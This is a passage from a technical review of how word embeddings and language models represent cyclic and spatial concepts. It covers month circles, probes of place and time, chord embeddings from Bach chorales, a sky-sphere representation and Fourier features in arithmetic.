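If the logarithmic scale is right, the symmetry of the years in GPT-2 multiplies the number of years before 2019 by a constant instead of adding a constant to it. The same mathematics would still apply on the new scale, but the choice of coordinate is itself a hypothesis. Modell and colleagues tried the logarithm only after even spacing had failed, and they tested it on only one century in one model, so another scale might fit equally well.

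The two accounts are mostly complementary. Modell and colleagues show how similarity between vectors would preserve the distances of a concept, and Karkada and colleagues explain where the similarity could come from. But the accounts conflict at very short range, where exponential decay makes similarity fall in proportion to the distance rather than its square. The full curve is then so jagged that its length grows without limit as one adds more points. Keeping only the first few waves smooths the curve, which might be one reason Modell and colleagues generally had to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions before the distances matched. Their own explanation is that semantic similarity includes much more than the simple distances they tested.

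### Reading dates and positions from the waves

The waves also explain a result that predates the theory. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, among other things, and fitted linear probes to the activations. On names not used in the fitting, the probes for the largest model explained 91% of the variance in location (R² = 0.91) and 84% of the variance in year of death. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

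A linear probe can read the time of year from a curve by adding up the curve's waves into a ramp that climbs steadily from the start of the year to the end and then drops back. In the classical Fourier series for such a ramp, the wave with n cycles has a weight proportional to 1/n. The first wave alone accounts for 61% of the ramp's variance, the first two for 76% and the first three for 83%. Since the slow waves are also the largest principal components, a probe that uses only a few components can estimate the date.

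Karkada and colleagues generalised this calculation to any number of dimensions D. They proved that with r principal components, the squared error of the best linear probe falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D) if slower waves have larger eigenvalues. Halving the error takes twice as many components for dates but four times as many for places. The theorem assumes evenly spaced points on a continuum without edges, but the predicted rate also held for embeddings of the years from 1900 to 2020.

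Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether a probe could predict locations even if the model itself had no map. If the model merely had a separate feature for each country, a probe could learn every country's position from the training examples and place each city at the centre of its country. To test this, they left whole countries out of the fitting. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction was, which would be 0.5 by chance. For the largest model, leaving countries out raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right place, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence for a real map.

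They presented their results as evidence that language models learn more than "superficial statistics". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much such statistics can explain by running the same kind of probe on fixed word vectors from GloVe and Wikipedia2Vec. GloVe, an embedding model similar to word2vec, represents a name as the average of its words' vectors. Wikipedia2Vec has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so two places with the same name get different vectors. Barenholtz compared these embeddings with Llama-2-7B and a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B, on the same test items.

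| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Order within countries, latitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The fourth column is a correlation, where 1 means a perfect linear match between predicted and true latitude after subtracting country averages. The fixed article vectors do about as well as Pythia on R² for location and about as well as Llama-2 on year of death. The comparison favours the vectors in one way, because a language model must identify the place or person from the name alone. But it shows that word associations are enough to produce most of the effect, as the co-occurrence theory implies.

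The same table weakens decoding as evidence for translation symmetry. All four representations order places poorly within countries, and predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96. Slow waves would produce such a blurred map, but so would a vocabulary that clusters by country and has no translation symmetry. Barenholtz also left out whole continents and found that every representation then did worse than guessing the average position. That result doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because a sum of waves fitted to one region can take almost any value in another. The shapes of the principal components are more specific evidence for the symmetry than probe accuracy is.

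Gurnee and Tegmark's finding is therefore something for the theory to explain. The theory conflicts only with the contrast they draw between statistics and a model of the world, since a map of the world can come from word statistics.

### Deleting the evidence

The months still form a circle in the right order when the co-occurrences between them are removed. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the entry for every pair of months to zero, as if the months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts, and recomputing the embedding with 1,000 dimensions. The inner products of the month vectors even came close to the deleted statistics.

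The information survives in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" belong to the warmer months. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences many words at once. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word i has a time tᵢ at which it is most common, and its probability at time t is P(i) multiplied by 1 + g(t − tᵢ), where g is a bump with an average of zero. Averaging over the year gives

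P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the time between the two peaks. Translation symmetry is therefore a consequence of this model and no longer a separate assumption. For example, if g is a cosine wave that raises and lowers the frequency of each word by 50%, two words that peak together will co-occur 12.5% more often than chance predicts, and two words that peak half a year apart will co-occur 12.5% less often.

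The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, the number of seasonal words. The months contribute only 144 entries to the matrix, however many other seasonal words there are. When N is large, deleting these entries disturbs the matrix little compared with the gaps between the eigenvalues, so the leading eigenvectors barely change.

This effect requires a limited number of dimensions. If M has no negative eigenvalues, an embedding with as many dimensions as words can reproduce the deleted entries as zeros. A smaller embedding keeps only the strongest patterns, including the seasonal pattern across the vocabulary.

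The researchers tested the explanation by building embeddings from the twelve months and a few helper words, again without any co-occurrences between months. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not put the months in order. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of helper words, and seasonal words gave a lower error than random ones.

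Word analogies are robust in a similar way. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to that for "queen", even after the relevant word pairs are removed from the text. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain why in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. In their account, the analogies already appear in the top eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix. Their latent variables are binary attributes such as gender, whereas the time of year is continuous. Karkada and colleagues combined binary and continuous variables in one model and showed that the circle still emerges, in directions separate from those for the binary attributes.

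The circle comes from a seasonal pattern across hundreds of words. The deletion experiment shows that the statistics of the months themselves, which produce the circle in the simplest version of the theory, aren't necessary. The months form a tidy circle partly because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" cover the whole year. The model assumes that the peaks of these words are evenly spread, which would be false for a text that mentioned almost nothing seasonal except Christmas.

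### When symmetric data don't produce a circle

Even with symmetric data, a network may not form a circle if it has room to store each month separately. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, which compress an input into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. When the list had 1,000 numbers, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with.

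This arrangement helps the network reconstruct the passage. Because "Christmas" and "December" have similar vectors, the presence of one is evidence for the other. If all twelve months appear in a passage, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel out, so the network doesn't wrongly add it.

In a simpler experiment, Prieto and colleagues used twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations and varied the length of the list of numbers that represented them. With fewer than six numbers, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and the network's ReLU removed the resulting errors. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension and no trace of the cycle remained. On real text, the months also became nearly perpendicular to one another as the list grew, though Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve at the same length. A penalty on large weights favours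 the compressed arrangement, because it needs smaller weights.

Word embeddings don't behave this way, because their training objective forces the inner products to match the statistics however many dimensions there are. The results of Prieto and colleagues therefore add a condition to the theory of Karkada and colleagues without contradicting it. Outside word embeddings, symmetric data should produce a circle if the network has to compress. Large language models do have to compress, since they have many more tokens than dimensions. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream.

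A map or a circle can also appear when the data have no such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to report the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so no two cities were correlated. The learned vectors still contained a map, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of unseen cities with an R² of 0.98. The network used this map. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 22% when the researchers erased only the map coordinates, but only to 93% when they erased everything else.

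Like the circles in modular addition, this map comes from the task. The researchers call features like these coordinates value-coding, because they store a quantity the network needs. The months in the autoencoder are presence-coding features, which record only whether a word occurs, and their arrangement comes from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by checking whether the arrangement matches how the features occur together.

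The check works well when only one cause is possible. It is less decisive for a large language model, because its training text contains both cyclic correlations between months and sentences that are easier to complete if the model can calculate with dates.

### From word embeddings to language models

The theorems of Karkada and colleagues cover only word embeddings, which are learned from just pairs of words. A language model learns from whole passages, combines the words in context and has many layers, so the proofs don't imply that it has the same shapes. The evidence that it does comes from observations.

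The predicted curves appear in Gemma 2 2B. This may be because transformers learn simple statistics, such as those of word pairs, early in training and build more complicated patterns on them, as Karkada and colleagues argue from earlier studies. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers some theoretical support by deriving concepts as principal components of the training statistics for models that predict the next word.

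For a more direct comparison, Barenholtz fitted a linear map from fixed word vectors to the activations of Llama-2-7B and subtracted everything the map could predict. This removed a third or less of the variation in the activations, but it reduced the R² for latitude and longitude from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Subtracting a random part of the same size made almost no difference. The language model and the word vectors therefore share most of the information about location that a linear probe can read. Much of that information is just the country, since R² fell to 0.01 or less when he subtracted only what the country labels could predict.

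The two kinds of model also differ in two ways that a theory of word pairs does not predict. Gemma splits a year into digits, so it gives similar vectors to 1735, 1835 and 1935, regardless of how far apart they are in time. Context moves May back to its place on the circle of months.

For word embeddings, the theory explains how patterns in the text produce the circle in the vectors, and the experiments with helper words confirm the main step. For language models, there is good evidence that the same shapes are present, but the evidence about their cause is indirect. A stronger test would be to remove the seasonal pattern from a body of text, train a language model on it and see whether the circle disappears. Karkada and colleagues made their deletions only in the co-occurrence matrix, and the language model they examined was trained on unedited text.

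## Musical chords and the night sky: symmetries beyond the circle

The calendar's shifts form an easy group to work with because two shifts give the same result in either order, and exactly one shift takes a given month to another. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory for months to groups without these advantages. They tested it on the chords in Bach's chorales, where the order of transformations matters, and on stars, where infinitely many rotations take one star to another.

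### From shifts to any finite group

The theorem for finite groups assumes that moving every word by the same transformation g leaves the normalised co-occurrence matrix M unchanged:

M(g·x, g·y) = M(x, y)

Suppose exactly one transformation takes any word in the family to any other. We can pick one word as a starting point and label each word by the transformation that reaches it from there. The association between words g and h depends only on the transformation that takes one to the other, so M(g, h) = C(g⁻¹h) for some function C, called the kernel. For the months, C gives the association between two months based on how many months apart they are.

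After centring, and up to a rotation of the whole arrangement, the coordinates of the word g are then scaled entries of the irreps' matrices:

√(λd/n) × ρ(g)ₐₛ

Here n is the number of words, ρ is an irrep with d × d matrices, and ρ(g)ₐₛ is the entry in row a and column s of the matrix for g. The number λ comes from the text, and only positive values of λ contribute.

The proof is short. Add up the irrep's matrices, weighting each one by the kernel, to get the matrix Ĉ = Σ C(k)ρ(k). Let u be an eigenvector of Ĉ with eigenvalue λ, and assign the vector ρ(h)u to each word h. Multiplying this assignment by M gives, for the word g,

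Σₕ C(g⁻¹h)ρ(h)u = ρ(g) Σₖ C(k)ρ(k)u = λρ(g)u,

where the first step substitutes h = gk. M therefore only rescales the assignment, so each of its d coordinates is an eigenvector of M. All d of them have the same eigenvalue, which means that a 2×2 irrep always contributes whole planes to the embedding and never a single axis.

### Transposing and inverting chords

A major triad is a chord made of a root note and the notes 4 and 7 semitones above it. In a minor triad, the distances are 3 and 7 semitones. If we number the twelve notes from 0 for C to 11 for B and ignore octaves, C major is {0, 4, 7} and F minor is {5, 8, 0}. There are twelve triads of each kind.

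Crans, Fiore and Satyendra (2007), in *Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups*, explain how two familiar techniques of composition act on these 24 chords. Transposition adds the same number to every note, so moving up two semitones turns C major into D major, {2, 6, 9}. Inversion subtracts every note from a fixed number. Subtracting from 0 turns C major into {0, 8, 5}, which is F minor. (Musicians also use "inversion" for playing a chord with a different note in the bass, which is unrelated.)

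The twelve transpositions and twelve inversions form a group of 24 operations. For any two triads, exactly one operation takes the first to the second. The result of combining two operations can depend on which is applied first. Moving C major up a semitone and then subtracting its notes from 0 gives E minor, but reversing the two steps gives F sharp minor.

This is also the group of rotations and reflections of a regular twelve-sided polygon. It has four 1×1 irreps and five 2×2 irreps, numbered h = 1 to 5. For each 2×2 irrep, the theorem predicts a plane with two circles of equal size, one for the major triads and one for the minor triads. Moving up a semitone means moving 30h° around either circle, and the text determines the angle between the two circles. Storan and colleagues left the 1×1 irreps out of their predictions because they already knew these were weak in the data.

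When h = 5, each semitone is a turn of 150°. A fifth, such as the step from C to G, is seven semitones, so it is a turn of 1,050°, or three full turns minus 30°. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the chords form the circle of fifths (C, G, D, A and so on). With h = 1, the neighbours of C would be B and C sharp instead. The symmetry allows both circles, and their relative sizes depend on the music.

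### What Bach's chorales show

Storan and colleagues extracted 24,374 chords from 371 Bach chorales, which are four-part hymn settings, and counted how often each pair of chords occurred within three places of each other. The 24 triads made up 78% of the chords. To test a proposed symmetry, the researchers replaced each entry of M with the average of all the entries that should be equal under that symmetry. The R² in this table is the share of the variation in M that these averages explain.

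| Proposed symmetry | Free parameters | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| One cycle of 24 chords, alternating major and minor | 13 | 0.699 |
| One cycle of 12, each major merged with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| P, L and R moves | 19 | 0.442 |

When they shuffled the names of the chords 2,000 times, no shuffle came close to 0.822.

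The last row is a useful comparison because the P, L and R moves generate a group with the same abstract structure and number of free parameters. Each move changes one note of a triad. For example, R turns C major into A minor, and L turns C major into E minor. Doing R and then L takes C major to F major and A minor to E minor, so if the statistics had this symmetry, F major would be as closely associated with E minor as C major is with A minor. This symmetry fits Bach's music badly. A symmetry hypothesis therefore has to specify both the group and how it acts on the words.

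The leading plane of the chord embedding is the circle of fifths. Storan and colleagues rotated the predicted arrangement to fit the real one and measured the cosine similarity between each chord's predicted and actual vectors. The average was 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chord names. The second and third planes, which belong to the irreps with h = 2 and h = 3, scored 0.94 and 0.80.

These cosines are less impressive than they look, because the researchers calculated the kernel by averaging entries of the same matrix that produced the embedding. They measure how little Bach's departures from perfect symmetry disturb the leading planes. A stricter test used half of the chorales to predict the embedding of the other half. The symmetric version of the statistics did almost as well as the raw statistics, which have 300 free parameters. It reached a cosine of 0.892 with 12 chorales, while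 the raw statistics needed about 50 to match it.

Most of this success comes from transposition, where order doesn't matter. We can see why by counting parameters. Under transposition alone, there are seven possible associations between two major triads (for distances of zero to six semitones), seven between two minor triads, and twelve between a major and a minor triad. Inversion turns major triads into minor ones, so it requires the first two lists to be the same, which removes seven parameters. It doesn't further restrict the third list.

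Transposition alone produces a circle of major triads and a circle of minor triads in the same plane of the embedding, including the circle of fifths. Inversion makes the two circles the same radius. The evidence for a symmetry in which order matters is therefore the small drop from 0.830 to 0.822. This drop is good evidence that major triads relate to each other much as minor triads do, but the shuffling test doesn't strengthen that evidence, because shuffling the names also destroys the transposition symmetry.

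### The same circle in popular music

Researchers saw the circle of fifths in chord embeddings before they had a theory to explain it. Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues trained word2vec on the chords of 88,874 songs from a website for guitarists (*Chord Embeddings*, 2021). In the resulting embeddings, chords a fifth apart were near each other, for both major and minor chords.

Their embedding also departed from the symmetry. Pairs of common chords, such as G major and E minor, had a clearer relationship than the corresponding pairs of rare chords, such as A flat major and F minor. When a chord had two names for the same notes, such as C sharp and D flat, each name had its own vector, with the sharps consistently on one side. A transposition changes the sound of every song in the same way, but some chords are harder to play on a guitar, and songwriters use them less. Nobody has measured how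 closely the statistics of these songs follow the transposition symmetry, so the theory explains this earlier result only by analogy with Bach.

The circle also appears in ChordBERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing chords (He, Smirnov and Li, 2026, *Modeling Stylistic Co-evolution in Symbolic Music Heritage Collections*). The main version learned from about 680,000 chord progressions, mostly from popular music. It treats each chord name as a single symbol, so the input doesn't show which notes two chords share.

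Storan and colleagues ran the Bach chorales through ChordBERT and averaged its activations for each triad. In the third layer, the leading plane matched the predicted circles with a cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled names. They chose this layer because its first two principal components already matched the irrep for the circle of fifths. They calculated the prediction from the similarities between the activations, not from the statistics of the training music. The result therefore shows that a transformer's representation of chords is nearly symmetric, but not that the statistics of chord pairs cause the symmetry.

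### A map of the sky in language models

The second test began with a finding by other researchers. In *Sky sphere representation in language models* (July 2026), Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that several language models arrange their representations of objects in the night sky by the objects' positions. They used 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 constellations and 15 others, such as the Crab Nebula. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what is nearby, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", and recorded the residual stream at the last word.

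Astronomers describe positions in the sky as points on an imaginary sphere around the Earth. Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted a linear map from the leading principal components of the activations to the three coordinates of these points. They left out one object at a time and predicted its position using a map fitted to the others.

They tried this on seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. In six of them, the R² in the best layer was 65% to 85%, and the median error was 12° to 21°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the predictions are usually in the right part of the sky but often in the wrong constellation. The method worked much worse on the seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

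The result depends heavily on the prompts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich began with more varied sentences and kept the kind that gave better results, which were sentences about close neighbours that made clear the subject was the night sky. With general sentences such as "the temperature of X is", the top eight components contained almost no information about position, and the top 32 contained only a little.

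### Ruling out a flat map

Star atlases usually give positions as declination and right ascension, which work like latitude and longitude. A model might store a flat map of these two numbers instead of a sphere. Successful decoding can't show which it stores, because probes can recover both kinds of coordinates. For places on Earth, the forum post *There is a globe in your LLM* describes probes that read three-dimensional globe coordinates from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average error of 535 miles, and Gurnee and Tegmark had already read latitude and longitude from a similar model with the same kind of probe.

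The two arrangements differ at the edge of the map. Right ascension runs from 0° to 360° and then starts again, so two stars at 1° and 359° are close together in the sky but at opposite edges of a flat map. Berdnikov and Liokumovich used this difference as follows:

1. They calculated the squared distance between every two objects in the space of the top eight principal components. Squared distances are convenient because the contributions of independent directions simply add up.
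2. They calculated the same distances for each coordinate separately, using the three coordinates of the sphere and the two of the flat map.
3. They fitted the observed distances as a weighted sum of these five contributions.

Declination is nearly the same as one of the sphere's coordinates, so the fit can't separate their contributions. But right ascension has its own weight, which was zero or negative, while the sphere's other two coordinates had clearly positive weights. This is strong evidence against a flat map in those eight components. The researchers also looked for a three-dimensional map that included each star's distance, but found no consistent relationship with distance.

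### Waves on a sphere

Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence statistics could explain the sphere. Storan and colleagues answered with a second theorem, which assumes that the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky.

The first theorem doesn't apply here because many rotations take one star to another. After rotating Sirius to Vega's position, for example, one can spin the sky around Vega by any angle without moving Vega. Only the parts of each irrep that are unchanged by such a spin can appear in the embedding. These are the spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart to sine and cosine waves on the circle.

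Spherical harmonics come in sets, and the set of degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 members. The three of degree 1 are simply the coordinates x, y and z, apart from a constant factor. The five of degree 2 vary faster across the sky and include xy and x² − y². The theorem gives an object at position p the coordinates

√c_ℓ × Y_ℓᵐ(p), where c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t)P_ℓ(t) dt, with t running from −1 to 1.

Y_ℓᵐ is the m-th harmonic of degree ℓ, t is the cosine of the angle between two objects, and C(t) is their association. P_ℓ is a standard polynomial (P₁ is t, and P₂ is (3t² − 1)/2). The theorem applies to a continuous sphere, so it holds only approximately for a finite number of unevenly spread stars. Storan and colleagues partly corrected for this by giving less weight to objects in crowded regions.

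Suppose, for example, that C(t) = eᵗ, which falls smoothly from 2.72 for objects in the same place to 0.37 for opposite ones. Then c₁ = 0.368, c₂ = 0.072 and c₃ = 0.010. After centring, the three coordinates of degree 1 account for 72% of the variance, the five of degree 2 for 23% and the seven of degree 3 for 5%. As with the months, the slow patterns come first because the decline is smooth. The theory therefore also predicts further sets of components with faster patterns, which a search for x, y and z could not find.

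Storan and colleagues looked for these patterns in the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich released. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mostly of degree 1, the next four were of degree 2, and then degree 3 appeared. The extra component at the start came largely from a direction that separates stars from constellations. Five of the seven models had the harmonics in roughly this order, although in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B one component of degree 2 came before the last of degree 1. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and gpt-oss-120b had no clear order.

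The match is closer for the slow patterns. For Mistral Large 2, the average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2. Both figures come from the best-fitting directions among several components, but the same search with shuffled objects gave only 0.12 and 0.17.

### Is it a sphere?

Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe the representation as a sphere. Storan and colleagues write that it "is not a sphere" but consists of spherical harmonics. These descriptions are compatible because they concern different properties of the same surface.

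The harmonics of degree 1 alone would form a round sphere in three dimensions. Adding degree 2 bends this surface through five more dimensions, much as the faster waves make the ring of months ripple, so straight-line distances no longer match those of a round sphere. On a round sphere, opposite points are 1.41 times as far apart as points separated by 90°. In the example with C(t) = eᵗ, the ratio is only 1.17.

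But the bent surface still has one point for every direction in the sky. If the symmetry is exact, distances along the surface are proportional to angles in the sky, because every rotation of the sky preserves those distances. Modell and colleagues describe the same kind of match for other concepts. So the surface has the geometry of a sphere when distances are measured along it, but it isn't a round sphere in three-dimensional space.

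The difference would matter in an experiment that tried to move a star to a new position by editing the activations. Changing only the three degree-1 coordinates would push the star's representation off the surface, so the edit would also have to change the higher harmonics to match.

Angle also explains only part of the arrangement. For Mistral Large 2, Storan and colleagues calculated the similarity between the activations for each pair of objects, sorted the pairs into 10° bins, and predicted each pair's similarity from its bin's average. This gave an R² of 0.49. Bin averages can follow almost any smooth dependence on angle, so about half of the variation must come from something else, such as the difference between stars and constellations. Across the seven models, R² ranged from 0.07 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.58 for Qwen3-235B. The symmetry is therefore much rougher here than in Bach's chords.

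### Four books out of twenty-four

The harmonics show that the activations are roughly symmetric, but not that word statistics caused this symmetry, so Storan and colleagues looked for the same structure in text. They began with 24 public-domain astronomy books and kept those in which the association between two objects correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between them. The four remaining books contain 131,000 tokens in total and mention 39 objects often enough to analyze.

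The embedding calculated from these books matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. But the way the researchers selected the books makes this result hard to interpret. The cosine of the angle is the function P₁ that defines the harmonics of degree 1, so they chose the books for nearly the same property that they then found in them. The shuffled baseline doesn't correct for this if they shuffled the objects after selecting the books.

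The degree-2 harmonics are a fairer test because the selection didn't directly favour them. They scored 0.39, only slightly above the shuffles' 95th percentile of 0.35.

The selection shows that some texts have the required statistics. Four of the 24 books passed the 5% threshold, which would be unlikely if none of them tracked positions in the sky, since only about one would then be expected to pass by luck. The books that passed include observing guides that lead the reader from one object to the next. A much larger sample, 17 million words of Wikipedia, showed no correlation, partly because many star names have other meanings. "Algol", for example, is also a programming language.

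Storan and colleagues suggest that the structure is weaker in the books than in Mistral Large 2 because the books are short. They simulated larger collections with perfectly symmetric statistics and found that 32 to 64 times as much text would produce a match as good as the model's. That is about 4 to 8 million tokens, which a large language model's training data could easily include. However, the model was also trained on a great deal of text like Wikipedia, which lacks this pattern, and the simulation leaves that text out.

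The model may separate the two kinds of text by context, which would fit the finding that the sphere fades when the prompt isn't about neighbours in the sky. As with the month of May, a theory of fixed word vectors can't describe this. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) partly links word statistics to real transformers. It reports that the average effect of attention across a body of text correlates strongly with co-occurrence and predicts much of how a word's mean vector changes from layer to layer. But the sky sphere is clearest in one kind of sentence, so an average over all sentences may miss much of what produces it.

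Neither team changed the activations to see whether the models' answers changed, so there is no direct evidence that the models use the sphere. Indirect evidence suggests that they don't need it to give coordinates. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich let the reasoning models reason before answering, the models placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within 1° of their true positions, far more precisely than the 12° to 21° that the sphere allows. One of these models, gpt-oss-120b, did about as well as the others even though the sphere is barely present in its activations.

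## Numbers and calendar questions: whether the circle does the computing

Researchers have tested in detail whether language models compute with the circles for weekdays and months. A question such as "what month is six months after August?" suits these tests because it has one right answer and resembles the modular addition that small networks perform by adding angles.

### Finding the circles and moving points on them

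In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the circles without searching for calendar words. They used sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries consist of single directions. One direction can't describe a position on a circle, so a large dictionary tends to cover a circle with many similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected the principal components of each reconstruction.

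In GPT-2 small, researchers sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups and looked at roughly half of the groups. Three contained circles: the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. In the larger model Mistral 7B, they looked at about 2,000 groups and found circles for the days of the week and the months but no other clear example. Related words had sensible positions on the Mistral circles, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

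They then asked three models to complete sentences such as "Four months from January is". This table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | Months (144 questions) | Weekdays (49 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 143 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 125 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 8 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does about as well as random guessing, so having a circle isn't enough to do the calculation.

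To test whether the two better models use the circle, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation at the name of the starting day or month. They gave the new activation the position of a different day or month on the circle, and set every other direction to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as substituting the whole activation from a question about that other day or month. They also tried points inside and outside the weekday circle in Mistral, and found that the angle determined which day the model used. This fits the later finding by Gupta and colleagues that the regions where small changes have little effect extend outwards from each day like spokes.

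The natural hypothesis is that the model answers by rotating around the circle. If January is at 30° and each month adds another 30°, August is at 240°. Adding six months, or 180°, gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of February. Engels and colleagues found another hint of this in Mistral. They took the layer 25 activations at the end of the question and subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day alone or from the number of days alone. The answers formed a clear circle in the remainder, and they suggested that the model might use the clock or the pizza algorithm.

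The interventions don't test this suggestion, however. If the model looked up each month's number and added ordinary numbers, moving August's point to October's position would change an 8 into a 10, and the answer would change just as it does under rotation.

### Ordinary numbers as waves

To tell the two possibilities apart, we need to know how language models add ordinary numbers. Ordinary addition never wraps around. Its symmetry group is all the shifts of the number line, and waves of every period are irreps of that group, so the symmetry gives no reason for a model to use one period rather than another. Pretrained models nevertheless use a few periods more than the rest.

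In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL after training it further on sums such as "Put together 15 and 93". Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The researchers converted each part's output into scores for all the possible answers, then broke the scores down into waves.

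Long waves favoured numbers near 108. Short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favoured numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by the period, such as even numbers or those ending in 8. Either kind alone left many candidates, but the five strongest waves together singled out 108. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answer was rarely right but often within 10 of the right one. The two parts of each layer also specialised. Removing the long waves from the attention outputs did no harm, and neither did removing the short waves from the MLP outputs.

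The short waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on sums, the model used only long waves and was less accurate. Starting with the embeddings of a pretrained model raised its accuracy on new sums to 100%.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, none of which had extra training on sums. They described the activation for each number from 0 to 99 as a combination of a straight line, which represents the number's size, and four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They called this shape a helix because a line combined with one circle gives a spiral.

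They tested the description by patching activations in GPT-J. They took a question with the wrong first number and inserted the activation for the right number, which raised the right answer's score by up to 8.3. Inserting the helix formula's approximation of that activation raised it by 7.2, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

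At the end of the question, the activations resembled the helix for the sum. In GPT-J, attention copies the two input helices to that position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that all three models use the clock algorithm. But they couldn't isolate the trigonometric identities that would combine the two input helices, and the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models.

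### Waves or rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a rival account, in which Llama 3 8B does arithmetic with many simple rules instead of one algorithm. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the arithmetic. Many of these neurons each follow one such rule. For 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many rules overlap, and the right answer gets the highest total score.

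Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to some type of rule, and they call these rules together a "bag of heuristics". In their view, the model neither memorises sums nor follows a general method.

This conflicts with the clock account less than it seems. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 4 follows a simple rule, but its activity also repeats with period 10, so it is part of a wave. The two accounts disagree about how the neurons fit together. If the model uses a clock, neurons with the same period should jointly cover a circle, so that their combined output points to the right angle for any sum. A loose collection of rules wouldn't need to have this structure. Sorting neurons by type can't settle the question, because it doesn't show how their outputs combine.

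### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked where the short periods come from. They computed the Fourier spectrum of the number embeddings in many models, including word embeddings such as GloVe, and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. Counts of how often each number occurs in text have the same peaks, presumably because writers favour round numbers, so a peak is poor evidence that a model has learned anything about arithmetic.

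A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read a number's remainder, such as its last digit, from its embedding. Fu and colleagues scored the probes from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy. A transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored about 0 after training on the same text, even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

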